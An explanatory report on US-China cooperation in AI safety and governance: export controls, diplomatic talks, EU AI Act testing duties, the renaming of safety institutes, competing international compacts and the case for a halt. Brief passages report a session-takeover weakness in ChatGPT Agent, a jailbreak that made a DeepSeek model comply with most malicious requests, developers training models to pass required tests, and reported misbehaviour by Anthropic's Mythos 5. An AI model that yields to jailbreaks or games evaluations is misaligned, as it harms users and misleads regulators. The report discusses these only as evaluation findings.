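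The biological weapons ban had no inspection system, so it is a better argument for verification than against talking. The former officials Chow quotes would add that the United States learns about China's weaknesses from such meetings even if China's conduct stays the same. China presumably learns about American weaknesses too. But the sceptics are right that attendance is a poor measure of success. It would be more convincing if Chinese developers delayed a release because of a risk a joint project had found, or let foreign scientists repeat a safety test on an unreleased model. Few American developers would currently give Chinese scientists that kind of access either.

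### Export controls, visas and lists of names

The law already restricts what American and Chinese researchers can do together, and most of the restrictions concern computing power, institutions and people rather than safety as a subject.

Chips face the tightest limits. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the H200, which AsiaOne describes as the company's second tier, and even that required a licence. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls further, including on chips in data centres outside China where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A shared research cluster with Chinese users, one of the ideas in the infrastructure category, would therefore be very difficult to set up with advanced American chips.

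American export rules generally do not restrict published research, but they do restrict controlled technology that has not been published. Showing that technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. The government also keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods and technology without a licence. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, and in March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted the meeting on red lines a year earlier. An American scientist can still discuss a published paper with people at either organisation, but should ask a lawyer before sending them unpublished software.

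Universities add their own checks. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance that tells academics to consider possible misuse of their results, a partner's military links and the partner's political environment. They point out that few of these checks cover the details of a particular technology, so they help academics judge the partner more than the project. They also note that rules written when a subject seemed harmless may be inadequate once it becomes a national security concern.

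The science agreement between the United States and China does little to support joint research on AI safety. When the two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. American law also denies federal research money to people who take part in foreign talent programmes that it classes as malign.

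Travel is another obstacle. A 2020 US presidential proclamation with no expiry date bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they have ties to institutions that Washington links to China's military. In early 2025, Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be arrested. Singapore and European cities are useful meeting places partly because neither side needs the other's visa to attend. Chinese law could also slow the sharing of incident records, because it requires a security review before organisations send "important data" abroad.

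Access to models is uneven. American researchers can download China's leading open-weight models, and the American institute tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without China's help. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from using its models, wherever those companies are based. A Chinese safety group that designs a test for Claude may therefore need an American partner to run it. This would be a modest form of collaboration, but it would not require exchanging secrets.

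### The official talks in late 2026

Government talks have moved faster than the restrictions might suggest. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York and proposed the AI incident channel (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Both mainly handle economic policy, so AI safety has become tied to trade talks. This probably helped AI safety get onto the agenda quickly, but progress on it could suffer if the trade talks go badly.

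A few days later the presidents endorsed the plan in Washington and set up a regular dialogue. The two governments' announcements are nearly identical, but they give the dialogue different names. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

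Meanwhile, President Trump was telling the public that he did not want new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Roytburg noticed the contrast at the time. The two positions can be compatible if the talks are limited to warnings and exchanging technical practice, which do not require American companies to slow down.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He planned an exchange of testing practices, which would fall between protocols and evaluations in the framework of Bucknall and colleagues. Officials could describe how they organise a test without revealing much, but explaining how they get a model to show its most dangerous abilities would reveal more.

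The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

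This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. In the remarks that AsiaOne quotes, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions". The second promise is much narrower, because a navy could keep it while letting AI choose thousands of small targets without a human. Bessent also didn't explain what counts as involvement, or how either country would know that the other was complying. The verification researchers could work on these problems if their governments asked them to.

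In his account of Shenzhen, as reported by AsiaOne, Bessent mentions no results from the exchange on testing. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to agree on import duty cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

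## How do shared research and common rules affect each other?

Most rules about AI, like the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, depend on technical work to define and measure what they require. Laws and elections also affect which tests researchers build, which models they can examine and even the names of their institutes.

### From a hacking test to a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A hacking test can become part of those duties in five steps:

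1. Researchers build a set of hacking challenges and a way to score an AI agent that attempts them.
2. Other teams run the challenges and find out what changes the score, as the British, Australian and EU teams did in 2025.
3. Experts write down the practices that make results comparable. Standards bodies can later turn this guidance into a formal technical standard.
4. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to test their most capable models for hacking ability. They also promise to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
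5. The Act obliges developers to evaluate these models whether or not they have signed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine those that don't, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU took these steps out of order. Legislators required evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" when hardly any such protocols existed. The institutes' mismatched scores in the Network's pilot test showed this lack a few months later. The third step is still incomplete for hacking because the Network's 2026 guidance does not cover agents.

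The code of practice stands in for a formal European standard until one exists. Independent experts drafted it, with Yoshua Bengio chairing the group on technical measures against severe risks, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is much more specific than the Act. Evaluators must try as hard as a likely attacker would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and their results must be reproducible. In most cases, developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies whose models get the same hacking score could make different decisions about release.

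OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties as the companies that signed, but it has to find another way to convince the Commission that it fulfils them.

For deciding which models the extra duties cover, legislators used a substitute for measuring danger. They presumed that a model belongs in the group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot test, that gives

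6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

or almost four times the threshold. Anyone with these two figures can apply the rule before testing the model. But the rule measures how much computing went into a model, and a smaller model trained with better methods can be more dangerous than a larger, older one.

### The same test with different limits

Suppose several governments agree to ban the release of any model that scores above 80 on a test of some dangerous ability. In the pilot, different instructions helped move one model's reading score from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. If scores on the dangerous-ability test varied in the same way, releasing the model would be legal in Britain but not in the United States, under the same rule. Its developer could also look for the instructions that produced the lowest score.

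Bank regulators have had this problem. International rules require banks to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets, and large banks could calculate that risk with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, compared the results and found that differences in method could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 per cent to as low as 8 or as high as 12. Two banks with the same assets could therefore need different amounts of capital to meet the same required ratio.

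Governments can agree on a measurement without agreeing on a limit. Police in many countries measure the alcohol in drivers' blood or breath, but the limit for most drivers is 0.08 per cent in most American states, 0.05 in Germany and zero in Hungary.

Limits on AI could differ in the same way. If a government allows a model whenever the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, the highest probability of disaster it should accept is the model's benefit divided by the harm the disaster would do. Suppose researchers everywhere agree that releasing a model carries a 2 per cent chance of some disaster. A country that considers the disaster 20 times as bad as the model is useful would accept up to 5 per cent, so it would allow the release. A country that considers it 100 times as bad would accept only 1 per cent, so it would forbid the release.

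Real tests produce a score, and converting that score into a probability of disaster requires assumptions about attackers and defences, which can also differ between countries. For example, a model that can break into old hospital computers is more dangerous in countries where hospitals still use them.

Letting each country set its own limits also works less well for AI than for drunk driving, because a drunk driver in one country rarely endangers people in another. If one government allows the release of an open-weight model, people everywhere can download it, including in countries that would have forbidden its release.

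### What legal duties do to research

Legal duties give companies a reason to pay for tests they might otherwise skip, and can also give testers access to models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to provide access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power, so it could lose access to new American models in September 2026.

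This demand can also distort research. Evaluators have more reason to develop tests for the four risks named in the EU code than for harms that no law mentions. Developers may also train their models to do well on whichever test the law requires, which makes the result a less reliable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Regulators can reduce this problem by changing the questions and keeping some of them secret, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

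### New names for the institutes

Politics changed the institutes' missions even where no law did. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He assigned the centre to test for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and to resist foreign rules he considered burdensome for American companies.

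In December 2025, the Network changed its name, replacing "safety" and "institutes" with "measurement, evaluation and science". At its first meeting a year earlier, members had worked on testing models, assessing risks, and dealing with AI-generated images and text. Of these subjects, the new name fits testing best. It is also easier to accept for a government that dislikes the idea of an international safety regulator.

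The technical work on severe risks continued under the new names. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with other techniques could take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute expanded its work. It began funding alignment research on a large scale, and the latest budget put another £500 million into cyber defence, testing frontier AI and protecting public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute also kept some of its broader interests, and in December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published a study of nearly 77,000 participants that measured how well chatbots change political opinions.

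Some work shrank or changed direction. Britain's institute stopped prioritising bias, and the United States missed the Network's second and third joint tests. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Part of it was ordinary safety research, which found that with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a measure that reflects rivalry with China more than safety concerns.

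The narrower missions therefore probably protected research on hacking and weapons but set back research on fairness. Nobody can say how the institutes would have fared under their old names. An institute's continued ability to publish findings that its government or partners dislike is a better sign of health. The British institute published such findings when it reported the misbehaviour of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The DeepSeek results are weaker evidence of the American centre's independence, because they suited its government.

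### Three proposals and what each would have to measure

Three AI initiatives mix common rules with shared research. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes that the G20, a group of large economies, will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary promises that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai.

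| Proposal | Rules or commitments | Research | What someone must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Principles on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use | New standards from the British institute, and its help with other countries' evaluations | Whether people can tell that a model is going wrong and stop it in time |
| White House Accord | Companies' promises of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Regular meetings on standards and best practice | Whether a company's controls work |
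| World AI Cooperation Organization | A common governance framework and common standards | Shared open-source tools and training for developing countries | How risky a system is, and so how strictly to manage it |

The Manchester Compact has the widest gap between its principles and the available methods. Burnham wants people to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong. But the AI Security Institute told him in a letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A government could sign up to this principle today without knowing whether any developer could comply.

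Britain's plan partly reflects this. Its first aim at the G20 is agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico analysis in the Greek outlet Enikos. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The institute, which depends on companies' goodwill to see their models, will now be proposing standards that those companies may dislike. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had already described the institute's path as delicate in October, as calls for regulation grew.

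Independent checks depend on what can be published as well as on access. Burnham suggested that outside experts might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, according to his transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An embedded expert would see more than that evaluator, METR, did, but governments and the public would learn little if the company could still decide what to publish.

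The White House Accord is more specific about who does the checking. Each company promises to have internal controls, a separate internal team that tests them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls should cover chemical and biological dangers and models that break into other systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty.

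In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for the controls are due only in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the auditors could start work before anyone has agreed what they should check against. The companies that hire and pay the auditors will also help write those standards, which makes a lenient result more likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* is more optimistic about self-regulation but argues that it needs the government and other interested groups to take part.

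A separate American scheme lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and its threshold is classified, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Secrecy may keep attackers from learning what the testers look for, but it also prevents other countries from adopting the same threshold or judging whether it is sensible.

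China's proposal puts more emphasis on access to AI. When Premier Li Qiang announced it, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The action plan China published at the same time is the best guide to what the organisation might do. Much of the plan concerns computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. On safety, it calls for managing AI systems according to their level of risk and for building a system to test them.

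Members would have to agree on which risks to test for. Under Chinese guidance from 2024, companies test their chatbots with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination to violations of "core socialist values". In China, this test is already a standard that supports a legal duty, but few democracies would accept all of its questions. An international version could share questions on fraud or weapons, for example, and leave political content to each country.

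### The case for research first

Supporters of starting with research, such as Chatham House and Yaqi Li, expect scientists' contacts and methods to make rules possible later, even between governments that distrust each other. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests is a good precedent. In 1976 a group of scientists from both sides of the Cold War began working out how countries could share earthquake data to detect secret explosions. They ran large trials of the system in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated the ban, much of the technical basis for monitoring it already existed.

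But that took 20 years, and the ban has still not come into force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. Research made the treaty easier to verify but did not persuade those governments to join. Rules on AI may be needed much sooner, given how quickly agents are improving.

### The case for rules first

The opposite argument is that companies don't use known safety methods because nobody requires them to. Casper and Mindermann think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Darren Jones, a former British minister, has called on governments to intervene with a new treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

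Good safety methods might go unused even when every company would gain if all of them used them. Suppose two companies can each run a safety test, and a company that tests loses time worth 3 units. Each test also lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth 2 units to each company. If neither tests, both get 0, and if both test, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If only one tests, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival gets 2. Each company does better by not testing, whatever the other does, so a law that makes both test leaves both better off.

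The law helps only if the test is good enough. If each company's test were worth 1 unit instead of 2, compulsory testing would leave each company with 2 − 3 = −1, worse off than with no law. Requiring poor tests may also waste effort and give the public false confidence, but governments that wait for perfect tests will leave useful ones unused.

Some rules need very little measurement. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. A government can require companies to keep records or give outside testers access before anyone has agreed how much hacking ability is too much. The case for waiting for such agreement is much stronger when a rule would limit a model's capabilities.

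Britain is seeking international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British companies with rules their competitors don't face, but it makes the law depend on other governments. The G20 leaders are not due to meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait that long.

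### The American objection to global governance

The American government rejects global governance of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that countries would benefit from AI through their freedom and independence, not through international bureaucracy. The administration's AI Action Plan had said that international bodies promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of these bodies.

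This objection is partly reasonable, since states do bend standards to their own advantage and voters cannot easily remove the officials of an international body. But it applies less to shared measurement than to shared limits, because American officials could help design a common test and still decide for themselves what to do about the results. A hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026) lists better AI evaluations among the aims that the Action Plan shares with an earlier bipartisan report.

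But accepting the objection leaves other countries dependent on American decisions. A dangerous model released in California can harm people in India, who can't vote in American elections. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, which Trump boycotted, as the Deccan Herald reported. In September 2026, under the American presidency, the G20 produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which opens with AI's benefits for productivity and industry. Burnham will need many of the same governments to accept a very different compact.

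### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think both orders, research before rules and rules before research, are wrong for AI that surpasses humans. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an international research institute to a group of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold together any more than one of them can alone. The two also argue that such an institute would need a ban on the same work everywhere else, or competitors would leave it no time to be careful.

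They also doubt that the institute could keep refusing dangerous proposals for decades while its scientists promised cures and riches. They point out that the Chernobyl operators had failed three times to complete their safety test before the disaster, and that NASA had postponed the space shuttle Challenger's last flight three times. Managers under pressure sometimes go ahead because another delay would be embarrassing. But two famous disasters don't show how often this happens, because launches that managers rightly cancelled get less attention.

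The alchemy comparison is persuasive only to people who already think researchers are nowhere near a solution. The British institute's letter gives it some support, because the institute knows of no reliable evidence that present techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems. But this lack of evidence does not prove that more research must fail. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that it must, since they want people to build such AI eventually. They suggest first finding ways to make adults more intelligent.

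Others who are less pessimistic also support a halt. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker urged the government to consider both a moratorium and an international agreement, while admitting that the times were not favourable for one (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

Even a ban on building superhuman AI would need some joint research. A ban requires less measurement of what models can do, but it still needs a way to catch cheats. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Inspectors can count chips without knowing how to test a model for deception, but they would have to find hidden data centres, and the limit would have to fall if better training methods let people do more with fewer chips. American and Chinese scientists would also have to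 develop inspection methods that both governments trusted.
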